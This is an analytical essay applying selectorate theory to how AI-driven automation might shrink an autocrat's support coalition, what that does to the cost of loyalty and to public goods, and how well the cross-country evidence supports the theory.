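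When members have roughly equal power, the stable sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, each one more than double the last. The series later reaches 1,023, 2,047 and 4,095, so a coalition of 3,000 would purge itself down to 2,047. It would stop there because 1,023 members are one short of a majority of 2,047. No real government would stop at exactly that number, since its members don't know each other's power so precisely, but members do protect a colleague when they expect to need the same protection later.

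*The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey by Egorov and Sonin (2026), lists the breakdown of the support coalition, along with palace coups, among the main internal threats to dictators. An automated army could cause such a breakdown without a purge. In the 2008 model, members keep their power as long as they remain in the group. A general whose soldiers have been replaced by machines under the ruler's control is still in the group, but he can no longer help other members keep their places in it.

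In the 2002 article, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that losing coalition members has two opposite effects on those who remain. Each gets a larger share of the ruler's spending, but the loyalty norm becomes stronger, so the ruler can spend less in total. In a small coalition the larger share matters more, so members who are sure of staying want the coalition to shrink. Above a certain size, they want it to grow.

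The formula for private rewards alone gives a rough estimate of that turning point, about 111,000 members for a selectorate of 300,000 with square-root values. With proportional values, members gain from a smaller coalition at every size for which the holding equilibrium exists. A coalition of 3,000 is far below either limit. Public goods would probably lower the turning point, but are unlikely to change that.

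Scarce skills could change this. In another illustrative case, where only 6,000 people qualify and supporters have square-root values, the turning point is at about 2,200 members. As the coalition shrank from 3,000 members to 2,200, pay would fall from $11 million each to about $10 million, and it would not return to $11 million until the coalition had shrunk to about 1,500. Members would then have a rather weak reason to resist small cuts in membership.

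Zeilberger adds that supporters may welcome a purge if they survive it. Fear of being purged makes the ruler's promises less valuable, so she has to pay the survivors more. On this view, supporters might stir up trouble among themselves to raise their pay.

These results differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about who will be cut next. Members have good reason to stick together when they all fear the next cut, but those who know they are safe have little reason to defend the others. Automation may make the order of the cuts fairly predictable. If machines will clearly take over logistics long before network security, the security specialists can watch the logistics officers leave and expect a larger share.

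A ruler might still prefer to keep secret the order in which she will drop supporters. Suppose she will drop half of her 3,000 supporters next year. If nobody knows which half, the price in the table is $183 billion a year. If everybody knows, the 1,500 who are leaving each want the full $333 million now and the others each want $34 million, for a total of about $550 billion in the first year. Uncertainty lets her spread the cost over time, but it also gives all 3,000 a shared reason to stop her.

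### New supporters who owe everything to the ruler

The ruler could also replace expensive supporters with a different group. In July 2026 the political scientist José Kaire suggested that AI might make this easier. Kaire (2026) says new sources of wealth give a ruler the chance to bring in new allies and weaken the established elite, in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, an interview about his book on repression.

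Kaire's main example is China. One of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the new Central Science and Technology Commission, and the state has promoted AI companies that follow Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent technology entrepreneurs. If the industry creates a new elite that owes its success to Xi's favour, he could turn to it for support and would have more freedom in dealing with the party officials and officers he depends on now. Kaire adds that nobody knows yet how far this goes, and he offers no data on AI.

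A new elite enlarges the selectorate, so the ruler can pay less for loyalty. The newcomers have particular reason to fear a rival who would bring his own people into the AI companies, because their chance of keeping their place under him (r) would be close to zero.

During the changeover, the old guard's loyalty costs more. Party officials who see the ruler cultivating AI executives have reason to think their own chance of staying in the coalition (q) is falling, and they can still remove her. The executives may not feel safe for long either. They are probably better placed than anyone to judge when AI could do their jobs, and they will have seen what happened to the officials.

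Kaire's research on earlier economic reforms suggests that rulers can also reassure a worried elite by repressing the opposition. When dictators opened their economies, insiders feared that a new business class would push its way into power, so dictators with strong elites often cracked down. Mexican presidents, for instance, repressed opponents they had long tolerated to make up for reforms that threatened the party's influence. Kaire says that about half of all autocracies became similarly more repressive after opening up.

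A ruler who can't promise her supporters a permanent place might likewise offer to keep outsiders from taking it. This costs her less than $183 billion a year, and outsiders bear most of the burden. But it wouldn't reassure supporters who fear being replaced by machines, because jailing opposition leaders doesn't make an officer's job harder to automate.

### Guarantees for people nobody needs

The ruler would gain a lot if she could promise to keep paying supporters after she stopped needing them. Supporters who believed her would be as loyal as those with permanent places, and the cost of their loyalty would drop from the amounts in the lower rows of the table back to $101 billion a year.

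The ruler's most direct guarantee is to pay her supporters in advance. A lump sum worth as much as $34 million a year for life comes to about $336 million per supporter, or $1 trillion for all 3,000, which is a whole year's revenue. Money in a foreign account protects the supporters but gives them no reason to stay loyal, so they could accept the rival's offer as well the next day.

An independent fund that paid every specialist a pension for life, whoever was in power, would not buy the ruler loyalty. Specialists would collect the pension even if they helped the rival, so the fund would raise r as much as q and leave the gap between them unchanged. A pension buys loyalty only if it stops when the ruler falls. The easiest way to arrange that is for her to control the pension, but then she can also stop it when she no longer needs the pensioner.

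A foreign trustee could in principle solve this by paying pensions only while the ruler stays in office and the pensioner stays loyal. The ruler would have to give the trustee roughly a year's revenue to make its promise believable, and trust a foreign government not to freeze the money. Her supporters would have to trust the trustee to identify disloyalty correctly and not just take her word for it.

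A government can cut the pensions of people it no longer needs, as Japan's did with the samurai. The government that took power in 1868 inherited these hereditary warriors, whose stipends took up roughly a third of its spending. In 1873 it introduced conscription, so it no longer needed them as soldiers. Three years later it forced them to exchange their stipends for bonds that gave most of them a much smaller income. Samurai in the Satsuma domain rebelled in 1877, and the new conscript army defeated them within the year.

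Many of the officials who abolished the stipends were samurai themselves. They kept their power and let their former comrades lose their incomes, as the 2002 model would predict of members who were sure of staying in the coalition. The samurai did get bonds, perhaps because the government still feared them a little.

Shares look more promising, because someone who owns part of an automated industry goes on earning from it after losing a job. But the state decides whether to respect shareholders' property. Russia arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the main owner of the oil company Yukos, in 2003 and then broke the company up. In 2014 an international tribunal in The Hague awarded former shareholders about $50 billion, which Russia refused to pay. Shareholders with such an award can pursue a government's assets abroad for years. A specialist who held shares in a state AI company and had no treaty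 to rely on would have a much weaker claim.

Legal guarantees need an enforcer who doesn't depend on the ruler. Judges can enforce them only if she obeys, and she usually obeys because officials and soldiers would refuse to help her defy a ruling. Automation removes those officials and soldiers, so a guarantee written into law in the first year, when she still needs them, could be worthless by the tenth.

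Colleagues who still have their jobs might enforce the promise of a pension for a time. If each group of supporters expects to retire next, it has a reason to insist that the ruler pays those who have already left. This is the same mutual protection as in the example of the three armed members, and it breaks down in the same way. The last group to retire will have nobody left to defend its pensions, so its members want their money in advance. The group that retires just before them has to consider whether they will still be there to defend its pensions.

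The specialists build the machines, so they have an option that the samurai did not. They could design the machines to require the consent of several retired engineers for any major change. The ruler would still need those engineers, who could demand their pensions in return for consent. This would last until the ruler found a person or an AI system able to remove the requirement.

*Political Succession* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2017) lists democratization, purges, and more spending on public or private benefits as moves that can help a threatened ruler survive. Democratization might also be the most reliable way to protect specialists after they retire, because a retired specialist who can vote still has some influence over who governs, and so do millions of others with the same interest in keeping the vote. But the ruler then needs millions of supporters, which most rulers with an automated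 army would hope to avoid.

### Paying now or waiting

Without a believable guarantee, supporters ask for more money sooner. But the ruler has more reason than before to delay paying them, because she won't have to pay anybody if she can stay in power until the machines are ready.

People whose only leverage is refusing to work lose bargaining power as they wait. The time needed to replace them limits how much they can charge, and automation shortens that time. In the earlier example, 2,800 of the 3,000 specialists maintained equipment and could not help a rival into power. As machines become able to do these specialists' jobs, their pay should fall towards what they could earn elsewhere, which may also be falling.

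It works much less well against the 200 who control the automated forces. A rival can approach them in any year before their control ends, and they have less and less to lose by accepting. With proportional values, the price of their loyalty rises to the full $1 trillion, or $5 billion each, in their last year of control. The ruler therefore has good reason to take away their control first and their jobs later, because officers who can no longer give orders to the machines may still be useful but cost much less to keep loyal.

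The ruler can also keep her plans secret. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that a sick ruler should hide the illness, and Melnick and colleagues assume that a ruler assures supporters of her affection until the moment she replaces them. With the same illustrative figures as before, a ruler who pays the secure price for three years and then drops everybody spends about $273 billion in today's money, instead of $1 trillion. Secrecy is harder to maintain with AI specialists than with courtiers, because she needs some of the specialists to build and test their own replacements.

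She may also have to wait before she can do without them. In a model by Liu and coauthors, dictators tolerate threatening lieutenants who are good at dealing with dangers to the regime, and the lieutenants use the time to build up power of their own. A machine that runs a power grid well on normal days may not be enough for a ruler who fears a war or a major cyberattack. Until she is sure it could handle an emergency, she has to keep the people who could and pay them whatever they can bargain for.

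Two Ottoman sultans tried to replace the troops they depended on. The Janissaries, an infantry corps that had once been the core of the army, had become politically powerful. Selim III began building a new army along European lines in the 1790s, but he still depended on the old forces in 1807, when troops allied with the Janissaries rebelled and deposed him. Mahmud II, who became sultan in 1808, waited until 1826 to abolish the corps. By then he had put loyal men in command of it and won over the artillery, which shelled the Janissaries' barracks when they mutinied against another reform that year.

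Selim's supporters could see their replacement coming for more than a decade and revolted before it was ready. The Janissaries of 1826 had the same warning but revolted too late. Two cases can't show which outcome is more likely, but in both, the timing of the revolt seems to have mattered more than the soldiers' pay.

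## How the mix of private rewards and public goods changes

In the earlier calculations, the ruler gave supporters only private rewards, so outsiders got nothing by assumption. In the full 2002 model, supporters also want public goods, and what outsiders get depends on how the ruler divides her spending between the two.

### Where the ruler stops buying public goods

Suppose the ruler has one more dollar to spend on keeping her coalition loyal. If a unit of public goods costs p dollars, her dollar buys 1/p of a unit, and every supporter enjoys the whole of it. If she hands the dollar out as private rewards, each of her W supporters gets only 1/W of it. She should move money from one use to the other until the last dollar spent on each pleases a supporter equally. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues write this condition as

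Vx/p = Vg/W

where x is the quantity of public goods, g is each supporter's private reward, and V is a supporter's welfare. Vx is the extra welfare from one more unit of public goods, and Vg is the extra welfare from one more dollar of private reward. The number of outsiders does not appear anywhere in the condition.

Turning it into percentages requires a formula for welfare. Melnick and colleagues add two square roots in their examples, which in this notation gives V = √x + √g. Supporters therefore value public goods, like money, by their square root. With this formula, √g has to equal p/W times √x. Private spending, Wg, is then p/W times public spending, px, and the public share of the total is

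W/(W + p)

The formula also sets the size of a unit of public goods so that the first unit pleases a person as much as the first dollar of private reward. If p is $1 million, the ruler can spend $1 million to give everyone in the country something worth a dollar to them, or spend W dollars to give each supporter a dollar. With a million supporters, the two cost the same, and she splits her spending evenly between public goods and private rewards.

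The table applies the formula to a ruler who spends $100 billion, with p at $1 million. These figures and the ones that follow are illustrations, not published findings.

| Supporters needed (W) | Public share of spending | Spent on public goods | Private reward per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 98% | $98 billion | $39 |
| 3 million | 75% | $75 billion | $8,300 |
| 1 million | 50% | $50 billion | $50,000 |
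| 3,000 | 0.3% | $300 million | $33 million |

The ruler in the bottom row still buys some public goods because the 2002 model assumes that supporters always want a little of each. *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* does not assume this. Its public good is all or nothing and worth one unit to every citizen, and the ruler provides it only if p is less than W. If p is 1 million, she would provide it if she needed 1,000,001 supporters but not if she needed 999,999.

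The rival in that model compares p with S instead. People don't know whether he will choose them for his coalition, so they may prefer a public good they are sure to enjoy over a small chance of cash. If p lies between W and S, he promises the public good, and the ruler beats him by paying her supporters cash worth at least as much to them. People outside her coalition would be better off with the public good, but they can't put the rival in office.

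### How fast spending would have to grow

A small share of a very large budget could still pay for good hospitals. A ruler with 3,000 supporters would have to spend about 250 times as much in total as a ruler with 3 million to buy as many public goods. If spending grew by 3 percent a year, reaching that level would take about 187 years. At 30 percent a year, a rate no country has sustained for decades, it would take 21 years.

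That calculation concerns the money the ruler spends on loyalty, m, and not her revenue, R. A ruler with fewer supporters also spends a smaller part of her revenue on them. With the square-root formula, an outsider's welfare is the same fraction of a supporter's welfare as the public share of spending. If s stands for that share, the loyalty equation becomes

m/R = [(1 − δ)/(1 − δ(W/S + (1 − W/S)s))]²

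A larger s raises the price of loyalty, because a supporter dropped from the coalition still gets the public goods. If δ is 0.9 and the selectorate is a hundred times as large as the coalition, a ruler with 3 million supporters spends 9.6 percent of her revenue on loyalty, and one with 3,000 spends about 1 percent.

With revenue of $1 trillion, spending on public goods falls from $72 billion to $31 million, or from $240 to 10 cents per person in a country of 300 million. Revenue would have to grow about 2,350-fold to make up the difference, which would take about 30 years at 30 percent a year.

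Growth on that scale could happen if AI systems can build more AI systems and factories. But it would have to come before the coalition shrinks, or outsiders would spend decades with far less than they have now. Many would also have lost their wages in the meantime, so even the same public goods as before would leave them worse off.

### If AI makes public goods cheaper

AI could also lower p, the price of a unit of public goods. If p fell from $1 million to $1,000, a ruler with 3,000 supporters would spend 75 percent on public goods, the same share as a ruler with 3 million supporters at the old price. Each dollar would also buy a thousand times as much, so outsiders would be far better off than before the coalition shrank.

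A much smaller fall in the cost, p, would keep public goods level. It would have to fall about 46-fold if revenue stayed the same, or 15-fold if revenue also grew tenfold. The gloomy prediction therefore depends on how the coalition's size, W, compares with p and how fast spending grows. A coalition of 3,000 is tiny if giving everybody a dollar's worth of benefit costs a million dollars, but fairly large if it costs a thousand.

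Public goods have to become cheaper relative to the things supporters buy with their private rewards. If machines made a supporter's villa a thousand times cheaper too, the public share of spending would stay at 0.3 percent, and outsiders would gain only as much as they would from a thousandfold rise in revenue.

Public goods may become cheaper relative to private rewards. Much of the cost of courts, nursing, policing and food inspection is staff pay, and AI could do a lot of that work. But very rich people spend heavily on things machines can't produce more of, such as beachfront land or old paintings. Sewers and flood defences would probably fall in cost less than medical advice, because they also need land and materials.

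AI can't make cash cheaper to give away. A cash payment to everyone counts as a public good, but giving 300 million people a dollar each still costs $300 million. Each supporter gets only one of those dollars, so the ruler can please supporters more by dividing the whole sum among them. The model therefore predicts no basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI, even where it predicts free medical advice.

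Cheap public goods are also bad for the ruler. In the example, her cost of loyalty would rise from about $10 billion a year to $96 billion, because supporters would have much less to fear from losing their places. She can't avoid this by refusing to provide the goods, because her rival would promise them. But she could restrict the technology, for instance by licensing medical AI only to clinics that treat her supporters.

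Bueno de Mesquita and Smith make a similar argument about taxes. Heavy taxes pay for supporters' rewards and also make life outside the coalition worse, which gives supporters another reason to stay loyal and lets the ruler pay them less. They quote Robert Bates on western Kenya after Daniel arap Moi succeeded Jomo Kenyatta as president. Politicians who had lost favour also lost their loans and subsidies, and Bates saw signs on their farms announcing the auction of cattle and machinery.

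### Whether money can replace a public good

The 0.3 percent in the table also depends on the formula for welfare. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say that public goods take up a larger share of spending as W grows, but their proof concerns the ratio of x, the quantity of public goods, to g, each supporter's private reward. That ratio can rise while the share of spending on public goods stays the same.

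If the two square roots are multiplied instead of added, money is of little use without public goods, and the ruler spends half her budget on public goods whether she needs 3,000 supporters or 50 million. If money is an even poorer substitute for public goods, a smaller coalition can raise the public share. With V = −1/x − 1/g, for example, that share rises from 37 percent with 3 million supporters to 95 percent with 3,000. Each of those 3,000 already has so much money that only better public goods could please them much more.

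The original formula seems reasonable for schooling, since a rich parent can hire tutors, but much less reasonable for a war or an epidemic, where $33 million may buy very little safety. A single percentage for all public goods therefore leaves out most of what matters to outsiders.

### What 3,000 rich people would pay for together

Multiplying both sides of the published condition by pW and dividing by Vg gives

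W · (Vx/Vg) = p

Vx/Vg is the amount a supporter would pay for one more unit of public goods. The ruler therefore buys whatever her supporters would buy if they pooled their money, and outsiders benefit only as a side effect. A programme that costs $1 billion a year would cost 3,000 supporters $333,000 each a year. Supporters with $33 million each might well pay that for something they badly want, but not for something only other people use.

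Defence is the public good the ruler's supporters are most likely to want. A foreign army that captured the data centres would take the ruler's revenue and, with it, her supporters' rewards, so both have good reason to pay for defence. Defence can still be unequal, because missile defences protect particular places. A ruler with few supporters would put them around command posts, data centres and her supporters' districts before she protected an ordinary industrial town.

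Disease control is less certain. A virus can spread from a crowded suburb to a general's family, so supporters would pay for early detection across the whole country. Once a good vaccine exists, they can take it without paying for everybody else's. They would pay for other people's doses only if their own protected them poorly. Automation would weaken even that reason to vaccinate others, because supporters with robot drivers, cooks and guards would have contact with fewer outsiders.

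Clean air in one city does not necessarily reach the rest of the country, so the model predicts clean air in the capital, if that is where supporters live, and little concern for a distant mining town. *Winning Coalition Size, State Capacity, and Time Horizons* argues that many public goods take considerable state capacity to plan, legislate and carry out, so the effect of coalition size depends on that capacity. AI inspectors could give a weak state some of it. They would help a ruler clean the air for her supporters, but would not give her a reason to clean it anywhere else.

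Rulers have often built schools and roads to raise tax revenue rather than to reward supporters. Educated people with good transport earn more, and a ruler can profit by taxing their earnings even if her supporters never use the schools or roads. Suppose a road costs $1 billion and raises local output by $400 million a year. At a tax rate of 40 percent, it brings in $160 million a year and pays for itself in a little over six years, so the ruler would build it whether she needed 3,000 supporters or 30 million.

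If machines do the work, commuters on that road no longer earn anything she can tax. She would still build a road from a mine to a port, and people living beside it could use it. Mass schooling would be harder to justify, since it would no longer raise revenue and her supporters can educate their own children privately. In the model, it would then have to be justified like any other public good, and 3,000 people would probably not pay to teach everyone else's children.

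Her one remaining reason to educate outsiders would be to get more qualified candidates. In the earlier example, another 6,000 of them saved her $53 billion a year. That saving would justify excellent technical colleges and scholarships for talented children from poor families, which might look generous from outside. It wouldn't justify a good primary school in every village, unless she had no other way to find the talented children.

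Other services are public only because someone decided to open them to everyone. A national health service for 300 million people, at $5,000 per person per year, would cost $1.5 trillion a year, more than the ruler's entire revenue in the earlier examples. A luxurious clinic for 3,000 supporters and three relatives each, at $100,000 per patient, would cost $1.2 billion, and the model predicts that the ruler would fund the clinic instead.

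The Soviet Union offered free health care to the whole population, while a separate department of the health ministry ran closed clinics for senior officials. So exclusive services don't always drive out general ones. But the Soviet state also needed healthy workers and soldiers, and this need would be much weaker in an automated country.

Even a very cheap service might not reach everybody. If an AI doctor cost $1 a year per person, treating the whole country would cost $300 million, or $100,000 per supporter. Supporters who already had an AI doctor would gain nothing from paying for everyone else's, unless treating more people helped to detect epidemics. Software is also easy to withhold, since a password can keep out millions of people at almost no cost.

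Face-recognition cameras at the gates of a guarded district let the ruler protect the streets where her supporters live without policing the rest of the city, so safety becomes a private reward.

Legal protection can also become exclusive to a ruler's supporters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues note that a ruler with a small coalition may let her supporters take other people's property. Where the state collects taxes poorly, this rewards them more cheaply than tax revenue can. Automated tax collection would reduce her need for this, and outsiders might face fewer seizures and demands for bribes but pay more tax.

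Bueno de Mesquita and Smith suggest in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* that free speech and freedom of assembly cost very little to provide, but that a ruler who fears revolt may suppress them because they help people organise.

### What outsiders would choose

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues work out what each group would change about the political system. Members of the selectorate outside the coalition and people with no say at all both want a larger winning coalition (W) and a smaller selectorate (S), because both changes make the ruler spend more on public goods. These preferences reverse in the blocking equilibrium.

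Outsiders gain much more from a larger coalition than from a smaller selectorate, though neither gain is large. The ruler with revenue of $1 trillion, 3,000 supporters, a selectorate of 300,000 and p at $1 million spends 10 cents per person on public goods. She would spend 33 cents if the selectorate shrank to 6,000, and about $1.24 if the coalition grew to 30,000 instead.

Outsiders and supporters would both receive more from the ruler if the selectorate were smaller. If specialists managed to limit how many people qualify, the ruler would spend more, and a little of the extra spending would reach everyone. But outsiders who supported such limits would give up their own chance of joining the coalition in return for 23 cents a year.

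Specialists and outsiders disagree about the size of the winning coalition (W), because members of such a small coalition who feel safe would like it to shrink further. Outsiders therefore can't count on the specialists to push for a broader government, even though the specialists may be the only people with enough influence to get one.

The size of the coalition affects what outsiders pay as well as what they receive. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe Bell, a small city in California where the city manager raised property taxes and the council received large fees. If his coalition was 1 percent of the residents, every extra dollar of tax per person gave him up to $100 for each supporter. If it had been half the residents, he would have had only $2 for each. A ruler with 3,000 supporters in a country of 300 million could raise $100,000 for each supporter from the same one-dollar tax, as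 long as outsiders had income to tax.

### Rulers who give from conviction

A ruler who wants to stay in power may still be kind, because after paying for loyalty she can spend the rest of the revenue as she likes. The talk in Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* mentions pet projects, civic-minded projects and a Swiss bank account as possible uses.

In the example, the ruler with 3,000 supporters spends about $10 billion on loyalty and has $990 billion left, while the public goods her supporters would insist on cost only $31 million. If she spent just over 7 percent of the leftover money on public goods, outsiders would have as much as they would under the ruler with 3 million supporters. This spending would not make her supporters disloyal, since they would enjoy the public goods too.

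A serious objection to treating the 0.3 percent as a forecast is that the model gives only the least the ruler could get away with providing. When she needs few people, what outsiders actually receive depends mostly on her own wishes, which the model leaves out. She could fund excellent hospitals, or a space programme and statues.

Bueno de Mesquita has used King Leopold II of Belgium to argue that institutions matter more than character. Leopold depended on many more people in Belgium than in the Congo, which he ruled as his private possession. During his reign, Belgium allowed strikes and restricted child labour. In the Congo, his agents used forced labour to collect rubber and maimed and killed people who failed to deliver it.

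The comparison between Leopold II's rule in Belgium and in the Congo shows less than it seems to. Belgium's parliament passed the reforms, and a constitutional monarch could not easily have stopped them. Leopold's record is good evidence that institutions can restrain a cruel man, but it doesn't show what a kind ruler would have done in the Congo.

A stronger reply is that generous rulers may not last. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that leftover money is a reserve a ruler can use to keep her supporters loyal in a crisis. If one ruler gives her reserve to hospitals and another saves it, the second is more likely to stay in power through a bad year. Over time, the rulers still in office would tend to be the less generous ones. But this matters less when the reserve is $990 billion, because a ruler could give away a tenth of it and still have far more than she normally spends on loyalty.

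It is also hard to tell whether a ruler provides public goods out of conviction or calculation. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith observe that some would-be dictators begin with liberal reforms because providing public goods helps a new leader survive the first months. A ruler's early generosity is therefore poor evidence of how she will behave once her AI systems are in place.

Still, the model can include other motives. In Melnick and colleagues' model, the leader values having people she likes around her, as well as survival and unspent revenue. One could add a concern for outsiders in the same way. Its strength would be hard to estimate, and a ruler's public statements about it are not much help.

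Supporters may also care about outsiders. At square-root values, each of the 3,000 receives about $3.4 million a year. If each were willing to give up a tenth of that to benefit outsiders, the ruler could please them by spending about $1 billion on public goods. That would be $3.40 per outsider, more than thirty times what the model predicts for selfish supporters, but still very little. Supporters' altruism can do far less than the ruler's because she controls so much more money.

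Outsiders who depend on one person's generosity can lose it when she dies or changes her mind. A ruler who wanted her public goods to outlast her would have to give many more people a say in choosing her successor. Bhutan's fourth king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, did something like this. He planned a move to elected government that many of his subjects did not want, and gave up the throne in 2006. The country elected its first National Assembly in 2008. But in the early 1990s his government had driven out tens of thousands of Nepali-speaking people, and those still in refugee camps could not vote in that election.

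## What cross-country evidence shows about coalition size and public goods

The model predicts that a ruler who needs few supporters will spend little on everyone else. To test this, researchers need to know W, the size of the winning coalition, for every country and year. No government publishes it, so they estimate it from a country's institutions, such as whether opposition parties can compete and whether the army is in charge.

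### Scoring a coalition that nobody can count

*The Logic of Political Survival* measured W with an index of four yes-or-no items. One came from a dataset by the political scientist Arthur Banks and three from Polity, a project that rates how democratic governments are. Each item counts for a quarter of the total, so W can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), who helped develop selectorate theory, propose a finer measure based on country experts' ratings from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project.

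| Index | Item | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Type of regime | Civilians govern |
| 2003 | Openness of recruitment | The leader did not inherit the office |
| 2003 | Competitiveness of recruitment | The leader had to face opponents |
| 2003 | Competitiveness of participation | Stable political groups compete for influence |
| 2022 | Election authority | The body that runs elections is independent |
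| 2022 | Opposition parties | They are independent of the regime |
| 2022 | Barriers to parties | Parties can take part in politics freely |
| 2022 | Succession | No royal family, army or single party controls who rules next |

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, give the formula for the newer index. They express each rating as a number of standard deviations above or below the average for all countries and years, and take the mean of the four results, w. They then stretch the scale to run from 0 to 1:

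W = (w − lowest w)/(highest w − lowest w)

The most closed governments in the data score 0 and the most open score 1, but the score doesn't measure how many people are in the coalition. The Soviet Union should score 0.5 under the 2003 rules, because civilians governed it and its leaders did not inherit their posts. But a Politburo of about two dozen members chose the leader, with a Central Committee of a few hundred behind it. That is far fewer than half the supporters a leader needs in a democracy.

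Neither index would reliably detect a coalition shrinking to a few thousand. Suppose a dictator who depended on 50,000 officers and officials automated most of their work until she needed only 3,000. With the formula and prices used earlier, the share of her loyalty spending that goes to public goods would fall from 4.8 percent to 0.3 percent. Her score might not change, since the same army or party would still control the succession. The newer index would do better with a president who put loyal AI systems in charge of counting votes, if the experts noticed that the election authority had lost its independence.

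The 2003 measure of the selectorate, S, is even cruder. It records only whether a country has no legislature, an appointed one or an elected one. Clarke and Stone found a correlation of 0.99 between W and W/S, so the data cannot separate their effects. This is a serious gap for studying the price of loyalty, because the data cannot test the model's prediction that 3,000 supporters cost far more when only 6,000 people qualify than when 300,000 do.

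A V-Dem policy brief reviews research on how the size and diversity of the groups that keep a regime in power affect its survival. These groups are closer to the model's coalition than election rules are, but the brief concerns how long regimes last and includes little about public goods such as hospitals or schools.

### The original results and the error in them

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues tested their predictions on dozens of outcomes, from infant mortality to black markets. They used regressions to estimate how each outcome differed between countries with high and low W after allowing for other differences, such as population. Their main tests compared countries in the same region in the same year.

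The effects appeared large. People in countries with the largest coalitions lived 13.5 years longer than people in countries with the smallest. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also imagined two countries that each started with an income of $2,000 per person. After a century, the country with a large coalition would have an income of $23,627 per person, while the one with a small coalition would still have $2,000. They suggested that institutions alone might almost explain the gap between North and South Korea.

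The problem is how Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues controlled for democracy. W and democracy scores have a correlation of 0.8. A regression that includes both estimates the effect of W only from the variation that W does not share with democracy. They instead used W and S to predict each country's democracy score, then controlled only for the part that the prediction missed. That part is uncorrelated with W, so they attributed to W the whole effect of the variation that W and democracy share. They treated income the same way.

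This technique, called residualization, gives the same estimate for W as leaving democracy out altogether. Clarke and Stone show this with government spending. Moving from the smallest coalition to the largest was associated with an increase in spending of 7.76 percent of national income, both when they controlled for the remainder and when they dropped democracy completely.

Income can affect these estimates even more than democracy does. In the original regression for national savings, the largest coalitions were associated with savings 12.6 points higher. After the correction, they were associated with savings 2.6 points lower, and income accounted for the entire change. Rich countries save more and tend to have large coalitions, so the original method attributed the effect of income to coalition size.

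The table shows what happened to some of the main results when Clarke and Stone put the real control variables back. Each estimate is for a move from the bottom to the top of the 2003 index. A country-year is one country observed in one year.

| Outcome | Country-years | Original estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 2,042 | 13.5 years longer | 2.7 years longer |
| Adult illiteracy | 2,709 | 36 points lower | 13 points lower |
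| Political rights (seven-point scale) | 3,223 | 5.9 points better | 1.2 points better |
| Corruption index | 407 | 4.9 points cleaner | 0.7 points cleaner, could be chance |
| Economic growth per year | 2,312 | 1.7 points faster | 0.5 points slower, could be chance |
| Government spending (share of national income) | 2,373 | 2.3 points higher | 4.5 points lower |

All six regressions control for population. The regressions for the first four outcomes and for government spending also control for income and democracy, and the growth regression also controls for civil liberties, political rights, investment and savings.

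The original estimate for civil liberties was also very large, at four to six points on a seven-point scale. The correction removed at least 95 percent of it, and chance could explain the rest. Of 70 estimates in the book's two central chapters, 33 either lost statistical significance or became significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70.

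The results for health and education held up best. Seven of ten health measures and three of four education measures still improved significantly with W, although most of the effects were much smaller. The estimates for doctors and measles vaccination did not shrink. Health spending, hospital beds, access to clean water and average years of schooling no longer showed a clear link to W.

The evidence on private rewards held up worst. The book had used black markets, the size of the construction industry and corruption as signs that rulers were paying off their supporters, and none of the three results survived. These measures were indirect. A large construction industry may hide payments to supporters, or it may just reflect a lot of house building.

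### Which control is fair?

Clarke and Stone are right about the statistics, and their opponents conceded the point. It is less clear that their corrected figures measure the effect of coalition size, which is the subject of selectorate theory. Three of the four items in the 2003 index come from Polity, and so does the democracy score. A regression that includes both tests whether some components of democracy predict longer lives better than the full score does, and coalition size could fail that test even if it matters a great deal.

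Another problem with the growth regression is that it holds civil liberties, political rights, investment and savings constant, although a large coalition is supposed to raise growth partly by improving them. If people invest more because a government with many supporters protects their property, controlling for investment hides that benefit. The corrected estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about 2 percentage points slower growth a year to about 1 point faster. One extra point a year for a century would make incomes 2.7 times what they would otherwise be. The regression therefore doesn't support the book's claim about growth, but it doesn't rule out a substantial effect either.

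Clarke and Stone tried to avoid the index's weakness by using a direct measure of W/S. The political scientist G. Bingham Powell had calculated the share of the electorate that voted for the parties that went on to govern in 20 countries between 1967 and 1994. With his figures, two results supported the theory, those for income and trade, while ten went against it and 17 were inconclusive. But Powell studied elections in democracies, where the governing parties usually have near half the vote, so we can't learn much from the test about a dictator with a few hundred supporters.

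Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Retesting Selectorate Theory*. They accepted the criticism of residualization, dropped the method, and ran new tests that controlled only for the elements of democracy that W leaves out. W had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. It also explained more of the variation than those other elements did in 25 of the 31.

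The two sides therefore reached opposite conclusions partly because they controlled for different things. Clarke and Stone's test makes it hard to detect an effect of W because it controls for a score built from some of W's own components. The test in the reply makes an effect easier to find. But if competitive elections save lives because newspapers report epidemics during campaigns, that test counts the benefit as an effect of W, even though the number of supporters had nothing to do with it. Together, the two tests give good evidence that countries with open, competitive institutions have better health and schooling, but much weaker evidence that coalition size is the reason.

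### Comparing dictatorships with each other

Most of the contrast in these data is between democracies and dictatorships. But a ruler who came to depend on a few thousand people would more likely be moving from one kind of dictatorship to another, so the relevant test is whether W explains differences among dictatorships.

In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, the political scientists Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson doubt that the concepts of selectorate and winning coalition fit regimes with no effective rules of succession. They also object to how the theory's builders measure the two groups. Clarke and Stone's critique supports the second objection. The 2003 index distinguishes between juntas, monarchies and civilian dictatorships, but there is no evidence that a higher score means a larger coalition. For example, a king may depend on 2,000 relatives, while a civilian dictator may depend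 on ten security chiefs.

The 2022 index partly addresses this. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used statistical tests to compare it with each of eight common measures of regime type, to see which better fit 30 measures of what governments provide. The index generally fit better, among both democracies and dictatorships. So its items capture something that matters within dictatorships. That could be the number of supporters, or it could be how much room the opposition has, which is closer to what the experts rated.

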